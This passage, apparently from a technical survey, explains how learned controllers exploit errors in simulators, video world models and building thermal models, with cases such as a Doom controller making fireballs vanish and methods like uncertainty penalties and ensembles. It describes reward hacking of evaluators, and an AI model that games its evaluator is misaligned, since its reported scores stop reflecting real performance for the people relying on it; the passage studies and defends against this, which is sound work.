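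Even a simple simulator can contain an error that a controller exploits. Habitat's robot was little more than a cylinder that moved in straight steps, but one wrong collision rule gave it a shortcut. Truong and colleagues' simple version didn't have that rule. They also found that a little measured detail helped. When they trained with random errors based on 6,000 measurements of how Spot's actual speed differed from the commanded speed, path efficiency on the robot rose from about 83% to 88%.

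The approach depends on having reliable software to control the legs. Truong and colleagues accept that it won't work for learning to walk or to handle objects with fingers, where the controller has to master the contact forces. This is consistent with the Minitaur and ANYmal results, in which controllers that commanded the joints directly needed a better actuator model.

### Testing in a second simulator

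Truong and colleagues also tested controllers in a simulator the controllers hadn't been trained in. For A1, a small four-legged robot, controllers trained in the detailed version of Habitat succeeded in 49.8% of runs there but in only 22.3% in the detailed version of iGibson. Both simulators use the Bullet physics engine, so testing in even a closely related simulator can show that a controller depends on the details of the one it was trained in.

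Good results in both simulators are weaker evidence, because the two may share the assumption that the controller exploits. Sliding along walls was the default in two other simulators of the time, MINOS and DeepMind Lab, and Kadian and colleagues describe it as common in Gibson and AI2-THOR as well. A controller that had learned to slide in Habitat might have passed a test in any of them. So even if a different group wrote the second simulator, the engineer has to check how it handles the events the controller relies on, such as contact with a wall.

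### Scans and video models as test environments

Much of the work on simulated testing in 2025 and 2026 has been about generalist robot policies, large neural networks that control a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. Testing them on hardware is slow because they are supposed to handle many tasks in many places.

One approach still uses a physics engine but makes the scene look real. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned short videos of real scenes into simulated ones and compared four policies in six of them. The correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene. Libero, an older benchmark, was much less useful because nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on it, although they ranged from poor to good on real robots. Success rates in Habitat had also clustered near the top.

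The other approach replaces the physics engine with a video model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each action. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that such a model could preserve the ranking of policies even though it still struggled to show realistic contact with objects. The Gemini Robotics team at Google DeepMind ran a larger test in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), comparing eight versions of a policy and checking the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The video model ranked the versions well on familiar tasks, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones. Each test lasted eight seconds, people had to score the videos, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

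Reported correlations have since become very high. Four papers from 2026 that present video models as evaluators are *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), *ProWorld* (2026), *PrimeSim* (2026) and *BWM* (2026):

| Source | Policies | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | Real robots | 0.98 |
| *ProWorld* | 3, on four tasks | Real robots | 0.95 |
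| *PrimeSim* | 8 | LIBERO simulator | 0.99 |
| *BWM* | 5 | RoboTwin simulator | 0.98 |

The last two rows measure agreement with another simulator, which may be a poor guide to agreement with a robot. In *BWM*'s comparison, an earlier video model called Ctrl-World had the highest correlation, 0.986. When Jain and colleagues checked Ctrl-World against real trials, it clearly misranked the policies. For each policy, they found the largest real difference in score between it and any policy that Ctrl-World had ranked on the wrong side of it. These differences averaged 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two studies used different policies and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but the first result would have been a bad reason to trust Ctrl-World in the second setting.

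Video models also tend to show success where a real robot would fail. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction describes a robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton, but the video shows a clean lift. The paper attributes this to training data that contained mostly successful attempts. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that both video models it compared made tasks easier than they were on the real robot. A controller can exploit this error if some kinds of failure are more likely than others to appear as successes. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes a way to make predictions more sensitive to failure but doesn't test whether this improves the ranking of policies.

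### Policies that had not trained against the test

The high correlations come from tests of existing policies. Google DeepMind's policies, for example, had learned from demonstrations on real robots, so nothing had selected them for behaviour that the video model overrated. In the Habitat study, by contrast, the controllers had trained in the simulator that later tested them, and the correlation for success was 0.18. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that exploits an artifact. Another survey, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), recommends testing evaluators under heavy optimization. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trains policies inside a video model, shows a grasp that succeeds in the video but fails in reality.

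Even limited training on a simulator's data can change how well the simulator predicts real performance. Jain and colleagues had to fine-tune their policies on about 350 simulated demonstrations before the simulator ranked them accurately, because the policies were sensitive to small differences in lighting and shadows. A few hundred training steps improved the correlation between simulated and real results, but too many made it worse. The policies learned to imitate people in other simulated scenes and were not rewarded for high test scores, so this was a mild form of exposure to the evaluator.

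Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested the effect of optimization directly, using a standard physics simulator in place of a real robot. They trained 45 policies for each of two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a two-legged walker, and fitted a learned model to each task. The learned models ranked the policies well, but when the team trained ten policies per task further against them, the policies' returns in the physics simulator fell by an average of 22 points for the cheetah and 29 for the walker. The original policies' returns had spanned about 75 points for the cheetah and 147 for the walker. The returns predicted by the learned models didn't rise on average, so the policies were not simply collecting false reward.

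Choosing from a longer list of policies can also widen the gap between the chosen policy and the best one available. When Ariq and Ahmad picked the walker policy with the highest predicted return from 32 candidates instead of 8, this gap grew from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalized scale. For the cheetah, it shrank. They propose using the learned model only to decide which policies to try first, and rejecting a policy only after trials in the real environment. For the walker, this found better policies than real trials alone when 16 or 32 trials were allowed, but worse ones when 64 were.

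## Controllers trained inside learned world models

A learned model that ranks finished controllers well can still be poor for training new ones, because training selects for controllers whose performance the model overestimates. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually call such a model a world model, meaning a rule learned from data that predicts the next state and often the reward. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models* that other researchers now use the term more broadly, for general-purpose simulators that support causal reasoning.

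### Fitting a model to recordings

The data are recorded transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the state s′ that followed. The model has adjustable numbers θ and assigns a probability T_θ(s′ | s, a) to every possible next state. Fitting usually means choosing the θ that makes the recorded outcomes as probable as possible:

θ* = the θ that maximizes the average of log T_θ(s′ | s, a) over the recordings.

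This average includes only recorded transitions. A wrong prediction about an action missing from the data doesn't lower it, so fitting the model doesn't require correcting the error.

In an invented example, a small vehicle drives on loose sand for a few seconds at throttle t, a number from 0 to 1, and travels 20t(1 − t) metres. At full throttle the wheels dig in and the vehicle doesn't move. An engineer has recordings at 5%, 10% and 15% throttle and fits a straight line to them by least squares. This is the same as the fitting rule above if the errors are normally distributed with constant variance.

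| Throttle | Predicted distance (m) | Real distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 1.77 | 1.80 |
| 15% | 2.57 | 2.55 |
| 50% | 8.17 | 5.00 |
| 100% | 16.17 | 0.00 |

The line is within 4 cm of every recording and would also pass a test on a new recording at 12% throttle. But a search for the longest distance picks full throttle, where the line overestimates the distance by 16 metres. If the line had been too low at high throttle, the search would not have picked full throttle, and nobody would have noticed the error. Where data are scarce, predictions can be too high or too low, and the search picks the ones that are too high.

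A neural network can fit curves that a linear model can't, but it is no better constrained outside the range of the recorded data. Its errors grow over many steps, because each prediction is the starting point for the next, and a wrong one can take the simulated system into states that never occurred in the data.

### The game in which monsters stopped firing

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, the best-known example, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller inside a learned copy of a level of the shooting game Doom. Monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs, and the player can only move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. In a longer version of the paper, Ha and Schmidhuber equate 2,100 steps to about a minute and count the task as solved if the average score over 100 runs exceeds 750 steps.

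"World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) fitted two neural networks to recordings of a Doom game in which the player moved at random. The first network compresses each image into 64 numbers. The second uses the current 64 numbers, the player's action and its memory of earlier steps to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. An evolutionary search then adjusted the 1,088 parameters of a simple controller, using only games simulated by the second network.

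In early experiments, the search produced controllers that, in some runs, moved in ways that kept the monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving, which is impossible in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". Ha and Schmidhuber point out that their controller also received the second network's memory as an input, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's internal state. This made it easier to find moves that steered the predictions.

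To remedy this, they added randomness. The second network gives probabilities for several possible outcomes, and the program draws one of them. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. The usual method is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the network gives a 10% chance that a monster fires at a certain moment. At τ = 1 the monster fires 10% of the time, and at τ = 1.15 about 13%. At τ = 0.5 it fires 1.2% of the time, and at τ = 0.1 about once in 3.5 billion draws.

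Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in the real game (the figures after ± show the spread between runs):

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

For comparison, random play scores 210 ± 108 in the game, and the best earlier entry on the public leaderboard scored 820 ± 58.

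The top row shows something closer to a broken simulator than to exploitation, though it is often quoted as an example of the latter. At that temperature, the monsters in the model don't fire, no matter what the controller does. Almost any controller therefore gets a nearly perfect score in the model, so the search does not select for dodging, and the resulting controller does about as well in the actual game as random movement. The controller that made fireballs vanish is the clearer case of exploitation, because its high score depended on the particular moves the search found.

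Randomness helps with both problems. It brings back outcomes that a nearly deterministic model would never produce, such as a monster firing. It also makes precise tricks unreliable, because a series of moves that steers the network's memory into a state without fireballs works only if each prediction comes out as expected. Dodging still works however the fireballs move. Jakobi and colleagues had used sensor noise on their small wheeled robot for much the same reason. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the game, so the controller did better in the game than in training.

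Too much randomness makes the model too hard to learn from, so the temperature needs tuning. This requires tests in the real game, where 1.15 worked best, because scores inside the model fall steadily as the temperature rises.

A higher temperature also doesn't add events to which the network assigns zero probability. Nor did the temperature affect the model's rule for ending a run, which required the predicted chance of death in the next frame to be above 50%. Ha and Schmidhuber used this rule because they found it more stable than drawing the outcome at random. In principle, a controller could spend a whole run at a predicted 40% risk of death per frame and never die.

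### Error bars and ensembles

An earlier defence was to account for the model's uncertainty. PILCO, a method Deisenroth and Rasmussen published in 2011, uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction an error bar. The error bar is narrow near the recorded data and widens away from it. PILCO scores a controller on the whole range of futures that are plausible under the model, so a trick that depends on one exact prediction succeeds in only part of that range.

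Ha and Schmidhuber judge that such methods help to some extent but don't fully solve the problem. One reason is that averaging over uncertainty doesn't penalize it. If the reward is distance and the prediction for full throttle is 16 metres, give or take 10, the average is still 16 metres and full throttle still scores highest. Gaussian processes also become too slow for large inputs such as images.

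Neural networks can handle large inputs, but a single network doesn't provide an estimate of how uncertain its predictions are due to limited data. Kurutach and colleagues therefore fitted an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same recordings from different random starting points. The networks' predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce. Imagined runs use different networks from the ensemble, and training stops when the controller no longer improves on enough of the networks. A controller that relies on one network's error gains little, because the other networks probably don't share it.

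The models in an ensemble can, however, share a large error. In the sand example, three straight lines, each fitted to two of the three recordings, form a small ensemble. Their predictions lie between 1.75 and 1.80 metres at 10% throttle, and between 15.3 and 17.1 metres at full throttle. The spread is 36 times as large at full throttle, which correctly marks those predictions as doubtful. But all three lines give full throttle the highest score, so requiring the controller to improve under most of the models would not stop the search from choosing it. The real error there is about 16 metres, nine times the spread. An ensemble's spread measures how much the models disagree, which matches their error only if they are wrong in different ways.

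### Shorter imagined runs

Janner and colleagues (2019) limited how far the errors could grow by running the controller in the model for only a few steps at a time, rather than for a whole task. Each run starts from a state in the real recordings. The reinforcement-learning algorithm learns from these short runs, using its own estimate of the return that would follow after each one.

Short simulated runs limit how much error accumulates. Suppose each step enlarges the existing error by 10% and adds another 1 mm. The error is about 6 mm after 5 steps and 1.16 metres after 50. Ten runs of 5 steps give the controller as much practice as one run of 50, but the error in each run never exceeds about 6 mm.

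Short runs have two weaknesses. The estimate of later return is also learned, so it can be too high in situations with little data. And shortening a run doesn't prevent an error in its first step, like the one at full throttle on sand. Short runs therefore work best if the controller keeps collecting real data as it improves, so that the data include the states it now visits.

### Charging for uncertainty

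Sometimes no new data are available, for example because further trials would be dangerous. Two methods from 2020 deal with this case by making uncertain actions less attractive. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a).

Here r̂ is the reward predicted by the model, u is an estimate of the model's uncertainty about that state and action, and λ sets how much the uncertainty counts. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, instead stops an imagined run when the uncertainty passes a threshold. If the rewards are negative, as in the motor example, stopping has to carry a penalty, since otherwise the controller would do best by ending the run early.

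Applied to the sand vehicle, with the gap between the highest and lowest of the three lines as u, the formula gives:

| λ | Throttle chosen | Predicted distance after penalty (m) | Real distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16.2 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 100% | 7.2 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 15% | 1.6 | 2.55 |
| 20 | 10% | 0.8 | 1.80 |

With λ = 5 the penalty more than halves the predicted score, but the choice doesn't change until λ = 8. The engineer can calculate this switch point from the three recordings, but none of them covers high throttle, so they can't be used to tell whether λ should be above or below 8. Above 8 the vehicle moves, but the controller stays within the recorded range and never finds the best setting, 50%, which would take the vehicle 5 metres. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, describe this as the general drawback of such methods, which gain robustness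 by giving up the ability to go beyond the data.

### Planning with a learned model

Model predictive control can exploit model errors at every step, because it searches the model again each time it acts. TD-MPC2, a widely used method that plans with a learned model, samples 512 three-step action sequences in each of six rounds of refinement, which takes 9,216 predictions for each action. Any of these predictions could contain an error that makes a plan look better than it is.

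Replanning limits the damage, however, because the controller takes a new measurement and searches again before it acts on a later part of the plan that an error made look good. A controller trained once inside the model doesn't search at run time. It still reacts to each new measurement, but with a policy it learned from wrong predictions.

But replanning doesn't change the model. On the sand, the planner would choose full throttle, measure that the vehicle hadn't moved, and choose full throttle again for as long as it was allowed to. To escape, it has to add the failed run to the data and refit the model. Refitting a straight line wouldn't be enough, because the line would now slope downwards and the planner would choose no throttle. A curve with a squared term fits all four recordings exactly and gives the right throttle, 50%. Replanning also comes too late if the first action does lasting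 damage.

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) looked for signs of exploitation in a planner of this kind. The planner starts with five action sequences proposed by a trained policy, adjusts each in the direction that raises its predicted return, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and repeats. They checked a version that looks 15 steps ahead on the task of swinging up a simulated two-link pendulum driven only at its middle joint, using three training runs and ten test episodes per run.

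The average difference between predicted and actual returns was small. Spieler and Behnke conclude that the policy may not be exploiting the model, probably because the model predicts only a short way ahead and perhaps because replanning compensates for errors.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers one task, in which a physics simulator stands in for reality, and the average difference between predicted and actual scores can be small because overestimates and underestimates cancel. The planner was also far from solving the task, averaging 147 out of 1,000. A controller that had found a large error in the model would have a high predicted score and a low actual one, but here both were low.

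Other results in the same paper look more like exploitation. On some tasks, planning further ahead or adjusting the actions more times lowered the actual score, although both give the search more power. Spieler and Behnke suspect that the model is inaccurate, especially when the planner looks further ahead than the model was trained to predict.

### When the uncertainty estimate fails

*Dream-MPC* also includes a penalty for uncertainty, and the tests of it show how such a penalty can go wrong. The main version of the planner uses several networks that each estimate the future return, and defines the uncertainty as

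u = (mean of the estimates) × (standard deviation of the estimates).

On a task in which a simulated dog has to run, Spieler and Behnke measured how closely the networks' disagreement tracked the actual return and the actual error of the estimates. They used rank correlations, which are 1 if two quantities put the episodes in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. Disagreement had a correlation of between −0.80 and −0.93 with the return, depending on how the controller chose its actions, and a weaker correlation of between 0.46 and 0.68 with the error. High disagreement was therefore a good sign that an episode would go badly, but only a rough guide to how wrong the estimates were.

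They then added the penalty to two existing planners, TD-MPC2 and a successor called BMPC, with the same weight on every task. On eight standard control tasks the average scores hardly changed. On tasks with a simulated humanoid the effects were large and went both ways:

| Task and planner | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a point, TD-MPC2 | 5,037 | 399 |
| Reaching for a point, BMPC | 4,125 | 2,279 |
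| Balancing on a board, TD-MPC2 | 240 | 208 |
| Balancing on a board, BMPC | 489 | 778 |

The formula may explain part of the collapse in reaching. If every reward doubles, the returns double, but the mean times the standard deviation quadruples. A fixed weight therefore penalizes uncertainty more heavily on tasks with large returns, and returns for reaching are in the thousands. On a task where all returns are negative, the product would be negative, and subtracting it would reward disagreement. Spieler and Behnke's own planner didn't show the same collapse, perhaps because it makes only small changes to the actions its policy proposes. It scored 4,348 on reaching with the penalty and 4,239 without it.

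An uncertainty estimate can be too small because all the models share a mistake, or it can be on the wrong scale for the task. It can also be high where the model is accurate, which keeps the controller away from good actions. A search that minimizes the estimate can exploit its errors, as with the predicted mismatch of walking gaits.

### Repairing the model with comparisons

*RENEW* corrects the model where its predictions are uncertain, instead of steering the controller away from those areas. New recordings could correct it, but collecting them can be expensive or dangerous. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose asking people to compare events the model generates, because someone who couldn't drive the robot can still see that the simulated robot has passed through a wall.

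People who compare events generated by a learned world model have to be asked which is more realistic. If a model of a maze lets the robot cut through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven, a person asked which run is better might choose the shortcut, and training on that answer would reinforce the error.

Each answer adjusts the model directly. For two single-step transitions A and B, to which the model gives probabilities p_A and p_B, the method treats

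p_A / (p_A + p_B)

as the model's predicted chance that a person will choose A. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to moving through the wall and 0.3 to being stopped by it. The predicted chance that the person chooses the realistic outcome is then one third. When the person does choose it, training changes the model to make that answer more likely, which raises the probability of being stopped relative to that of passing through.

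*RENEW* trains an ensemble of three models and uses more comparisons for states where their predictions differ, because most comparisons would otherwise be wasted on events that the model already predicts well. After each round, it recalculates the disagreement and chooses new comparisons.

To test the repair, the team fitted models of small mazes to 500 recorded transitions for each member of the ensemble and then corrected them with 1,600 comparisons. The table shows the percentage of transitions that the model predicts correctly:

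| Maze size | Before repair | Questions chosen uniformly | *RENEW* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

Choosing comparisons carefully can also avoid making the model worse. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 comparisons chosen uniformly made the fitted model slightly worse, apparently by overwriting things it had already learned. The same number chosen by disagreement reduced its error by about a third.

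Each comparison carries little information, though, so recorded transitions are far more efficient when they are available. Learning a model from scratch took about a million comparisons to match or beat what 1,000 recorded transitions achieved.

*RENEW* also chooses its questions using the same uncertainty estimate that causes trouble for penalties. On two classic control tasks with continuous motion, uniform questions did better in the setting that allowed the most training steps. In the task of driving an underpowered car up a hill, the remaining error was 0.0004 with uniform questions and 0.0050 with *RENEW*. Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute this partly to disagreement among the three models being a noisier sign of error when the states are continuous. When all three models make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to direct questions toward it.

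The team measured how accurate the repaired models were, but didn't train a controller in one and measure its real return. That test matters because about one prediction in twenty was still wrong in the largest maze, and a single false gap in a wall can lead a search to plan a route that the real maze blocks. A program that knew the true rules answered all the questions, so nobody has yet shown how the method copes with human mistakes.

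### A robot arm trained in a video model

For robots that work from camera images, the learned model is now often a video generator, and the same defences are reappearing in new forms. *PlayWorld* (2026) notes that when a robot handles objects, even small errors can quickly grow into hallucinated events, which make training unstable. It addresses this with broader data, collected while the robot plays with objects on its own. *HaWMPO* (2026) scores how much of an imagined run is hallucinated and uses the score to reduce the effect of false rewards, similar to MOPO's penalty.

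In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested on hardware whether training in such a model helps. They started with a generalist robot policy trained to imitate recorded demonstrations, then improved it by reinforcement learning inside the video model that Quevedo and colleagues had built for testing policies.

Training begins with a single image and an instruction. The policy acts for up to 40 steps in the video model, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, judges from the video whether the robot completed the task. The program repeats each task eight times and compares the results. If two of the eight attempts succeed, it makes the actions in those two more likely and those in the other six less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the attempts don't change the policy.

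A controller can exploit two learned systems here, the video model and the judge. The team also left out the usual KL penalty, which would have kept the policy close to its starting point.

The robot trials used a public test station with a WidowX arm and four tasks, with ten trials per task repeated five times. Sharma and colleagues compared their policy with the original one, with one trained further by imitating imagined runs that the judge had marked as successful, and with one trained by reinforcement learning in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator of the same robot. The table gives success rates on the real arm:

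| Task | Original policy | Imitating imagined successes | Training in SIMPLER | Training in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Eggplant into the sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Eggplant into the basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |

The gains on the two eggplant tasks are much larger than the reported standard errors, which are mostly 10 percentage points or less. The policy learned something useful about the real arm despite any errors in the video model. That policy had not trained on these four tasks, whereas the policy from SIMPLER had trained in digital twins of the test station.

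The comparison with SIMPLER is harder to interpret because the two policies also had different rewards. The original policy almost never completed a task in SIMPLER, apart from closing the drawer, so the team gave partial credit for each step in SIMPLER and used a pass-or-fail reward only in the video model. Some of the difference in performance on the robot may come from the reward or the choice of training tasks.

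These figures compare finished policies, so they don't show how much longer training could continue before the policies started to exploit the model. Measuring that would require robot trials at several points during training, similar to Kieto's tests in the battle game. The team tested its policies before putting them on the robot, partly to make sure they were safe, but it used the same video model they had trained in. Any error the policies had learned to exploit would therefore also be present in the tests.

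Sharma and colleagues also describe keeping the video model accurate as the policy changes by training it further on recordings of the policy's runs on the real robot. World-VLA-Loop, a system described in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, likewise feeds the updated policy's runs back into its model, because a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only the changed policy reaches.

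## Building heating models in which cooling warms the room

Rooms change temperature slowly, so a heating controller that learned by trial and error in a real building could need thousands of days of practice. Many buildings already have years of temperature records, so another option is to fit a model to those records and train the controller on the model. Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021), in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, fitted several models to more than three years of records from an apartment in Switzerland. One of them, an LSTM, is a standard neural network that carries a memory from one time step to the next. It had the lowest error on the training data, but it predicted a warmer room with the cooling on than with the heating on.

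Error on held-out data was only a weak sign that the LSTMs responded incorrectly. The average squared error of five LSTMs on this data was about 18% higher than that of networks constrained to respond correctly, and the best LSTM did as well as the average constrained network.

### What the records leave out

People heat buildings in cold weather and cool them in hot weather, so ordinary records hardly ever show heating in summer or cooling in winter. An invented example shows why this matters. On summer afternoons, a room settles at

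room temperature = 24 + 0.5 × (outdoor temperature − 24) − 1 × (cooling power in kW).

The thermostat supplies 0.4 kW of cooling for every degree that the outdoor temperature is above 24 °C, which produces these records:

| Outdoor temperature (°C) | Cooling (kW) | Room temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 24.0 |
| 29 | 2 | 24.5 |
| 34 | 4 | 25.0 |

The true formula fits the records exactly, but so do two false ones:

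- No effect: room temperature = 24 + 0.1 × (outdoor temperature − 24)
- Wrong direction: room temperature = 24 + 0.25 × (cooling power)

Cooling always rises in step with the outdoor temperature, so data from a thousand more afternoons under the same thermostat would not show which formula is right.

Something similar probably happened in the Swiss apartment. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (Di Natale, Svetozarevic et al., 2022), a follow-up on three of its rooms, used an LSTM to predict temperatures with one room heated, cooled or left alone. The predictions were almost identical, and sometimes lower with heating than with cooling. The researchers suspect that the network had learned how the building and its thermostat behave together (the closed-loop response) instead of how the building alone responds to heating and cooling (the open-loop response). Large east-facing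 windows make the apartment sensitive to the weather, and the several controllers that had run there all reacted to the weather in much the same way.

Simpler models also got the physics wrong. A linear heat-flow model fitted by least squares had some physically impossible constants, and a standard statistical model predicted that heating in the middle room would have a cooling effect.

### What a cost-minimizing controller would do

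The steps below are inferred from the invented formulas. A controller has to keep the room at or below 25 °C on a 34 °C afternoon, using as little electricity as possible.

1. The controller tries different amounts of cooling in the model.
2. The no-effect formula predicts 25 °C for every amount. The wrong-direction formula predicts 25 °C with 4 kW of cooling and 24 °C with none.
3. With either formula, no cooling meets the limit at the lowest cost, so the controller switches the cooling off.
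4. The real room warms to 29 °C.
5. The controller measures 29 °C, searches the same formula again and leaves the cooling off.

If the limit were 23.5 °C and the system could also heat, the wrong-direction formula would give 2 kW of heating, and the room would reach 31 °C.

Both false formulas predict well as long as the old thermostat controls the building. The controller departs from the thermostat's pattern because the model wrongly predicts that the change will save energy without reducing comfort. Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique.

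Jiang and Dong (2024), in *Modularized Neural Network Incorporating Physical Priors for Smart Building Control*, observed this failure in a simulated house. They used EnergyPlus, a detailed building simulator, in place of a real house in Denver in summer. They fitted an LSTM and a physically constrained network to its data, then used each model for predictive control. The table measures discomfort in degree-hours, where one degree-hour means one degree too warm for one hour:

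| Controller | Model's average prediction error (°C) | Discomfort on the example day (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| On-off thermostat | no model | 14 |
| Predictive control with the LSTM | 0.36 | 89 |
| Predictive control with the constrained network | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The LSTM predicted that more cooling could warm the house and that switching the cooling off would barely change the temperature. The controller therefore tended towards heating to cool the house. Heating wasn't available in summer, so the system stayed off.

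In Jiang and Dong's paper, subtitled "Accuracy or Consistency?", the model with twice the prediction error was far better for control. This result comes from one day in one simulated house. Part of the constrained controller's lead over the thermostat came from cooling the house before people returned, whereas the thermostat needed almost five hours to catch up. Both predictive controllers looked ahead, so looking ahead can't explain the gap between them.

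### Fixing the direction of the effect

Di Natale and colleagues solve the problem by not letting the neural network estimate the effect of heating and cooling at all. Their model predicts the room temperature T as the sum of two parts, D and E. A neural network computes D from sunlight, the time of day, the day of the week and the month. Beside it, a linear module updates E every 15 minutes:

E(next) = E + a·u − b·(T − T_out) − c·(T − T_adj).

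Here u is the heating power, which is negative for cooling, T_out is the outdoor temperature and T_adj is the temperature of the adjacent room. The constant a sets the strength of heating, b the strength of heat loss to the outside, and c the strength of heat loss to the adjacent room. When the system is cooling, the constant d replaces a.

One unit of heating power in a single step changes the temperature j steps later by

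a·(1 − b − c)^(j−1).

This is positive whenever a is positive and b + c is less than 1. The neural network cannot make it negative, because heating power is not one of the network's inputs. With the team's starting values for b and c, about 62% of the warming from 15 minutes of heating remains a day later.

The 2021 version didn't force the constants to stay positive during training, although in practice they did. The 2022 version keeps them positive by multiplying each positive starting value by an exponential.

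The team compared the new model with a resistance-capacitance model, which treats a building like an electrical circuit in which walls resist the flow of heat and the building stores it. The table shows the average error for one bedroom on held-back records:

| Hours ahead | Resistance-capacitance model (°C) | Physically consistent network (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
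| 24 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 72 | 1.48 | 0.88 |

After three days, the new model's error was about 40% lower than the resistance-capacitance model's. It did worse in the first hour because it reproduces the previous three hours before forecasting, so its forecast can start from a slightly wrong temperature. The team notes that the resistance-capacitance model was simple and that a better physical model might narrow the gap.

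### A penalty instead of a fixed sign

Another way to add physics is to penalize violations during training. Gokhale, Claessens and Develder (2021), in *Physics Informed Neural Networks for Control Oriented Thermal Modeling of Buildings*, train a network to minimize

prediction error + λ × violation of the heat-flow equations,

where λ sets how much the physics counts. In their tests on simulated data and on records from a real cold store, this improved longer forecasts and reduced the amount of training data needed. They tested only predictions, not controllers.

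Di Natale and colleagues tried a different penalty in their three-room study, one that charged the network for each response in the wrong direction. This table compares average errors over three-day forecasts:

| Model | Average error (°C) | Response to heating and cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear heat-flow model | 1.79 | Right direction, but very weak |
| LSTM | 1.27 | Very weak, sometimes in the wrong direction |
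| LSTM with penalty | 1.37 | Very weak, sometimes in the wrong direction |
| Physically consistent networks (three versions) | 1.17 to 1.25 | Right direction by design |

The penalty made the network's responses smaller but didn't change the share that were wrong. This is probably because the penalty grew with the size of each wrong response, so training could reduce it by weakening every response. The team used one large value of λ without tuning it, so another value might have worked better.

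### The right direction but the wrong size

A controller needs a model that gets the size of the effect right as well as its direction. Before training their single-room model, Di Natale and colleagues set a and d by a rule of thumb, under which four hours at full power would warm or cool the room by 2 °C. Training changed these figures to 2.01 and 1.97 °C. The guess may have been very good, but it seems more likely that the records held little information about the size of the effect, because the team found that training didn't always recover plausible constants from unrealistic starting values.

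In the invented room, any assumed cooling effect can fit the records if the effect of the outdoor temperature changes to match. The next table shows what happens on a 34 °C afternoon if the occupants accept 26 °C to save energy:

| Assumed effect of 1 kW of cooling (°C) | Cooling chosen (kW) | Real room temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.0 | 27.0 |
| −1 (true) | 3.0 | 26.0 |
| −2 | 3.5 | 25.5 |

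With the old limit of 25 °C, the controller would choose 4 kW using any of the three models, as the thermostat did. A model with the correct sign for the effect of cooling therefore keeps the controller from switching the cooling off, but the controller can do better than the thermostat only if the size of the effect is also correct.

Jiang and Dong found that one of their constrained networks predicted temperatures more accurately than the version in the control test and always responded in the right direction. But its predicted temperature barely changed between no cooling and maximum cooling, so it would be a poor guide to how much cooling to use.

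### Trials in real buildings

Controllers trained on learned models have worked in real buildings. Jiang, Wang and Dong (2025), in *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller in a constrained network and ran it for three months in a student office in Syracuse, New York. The controller set the temperature and flow of the supply air and the amount of outdoor air. Compared with standard control rules, it reduced the load on the heating and cooling coils by about 31%, mainly by using cold outdoor air for cooling. Average daily discomfort fell from 1.04 to 0.07 degree-hours.

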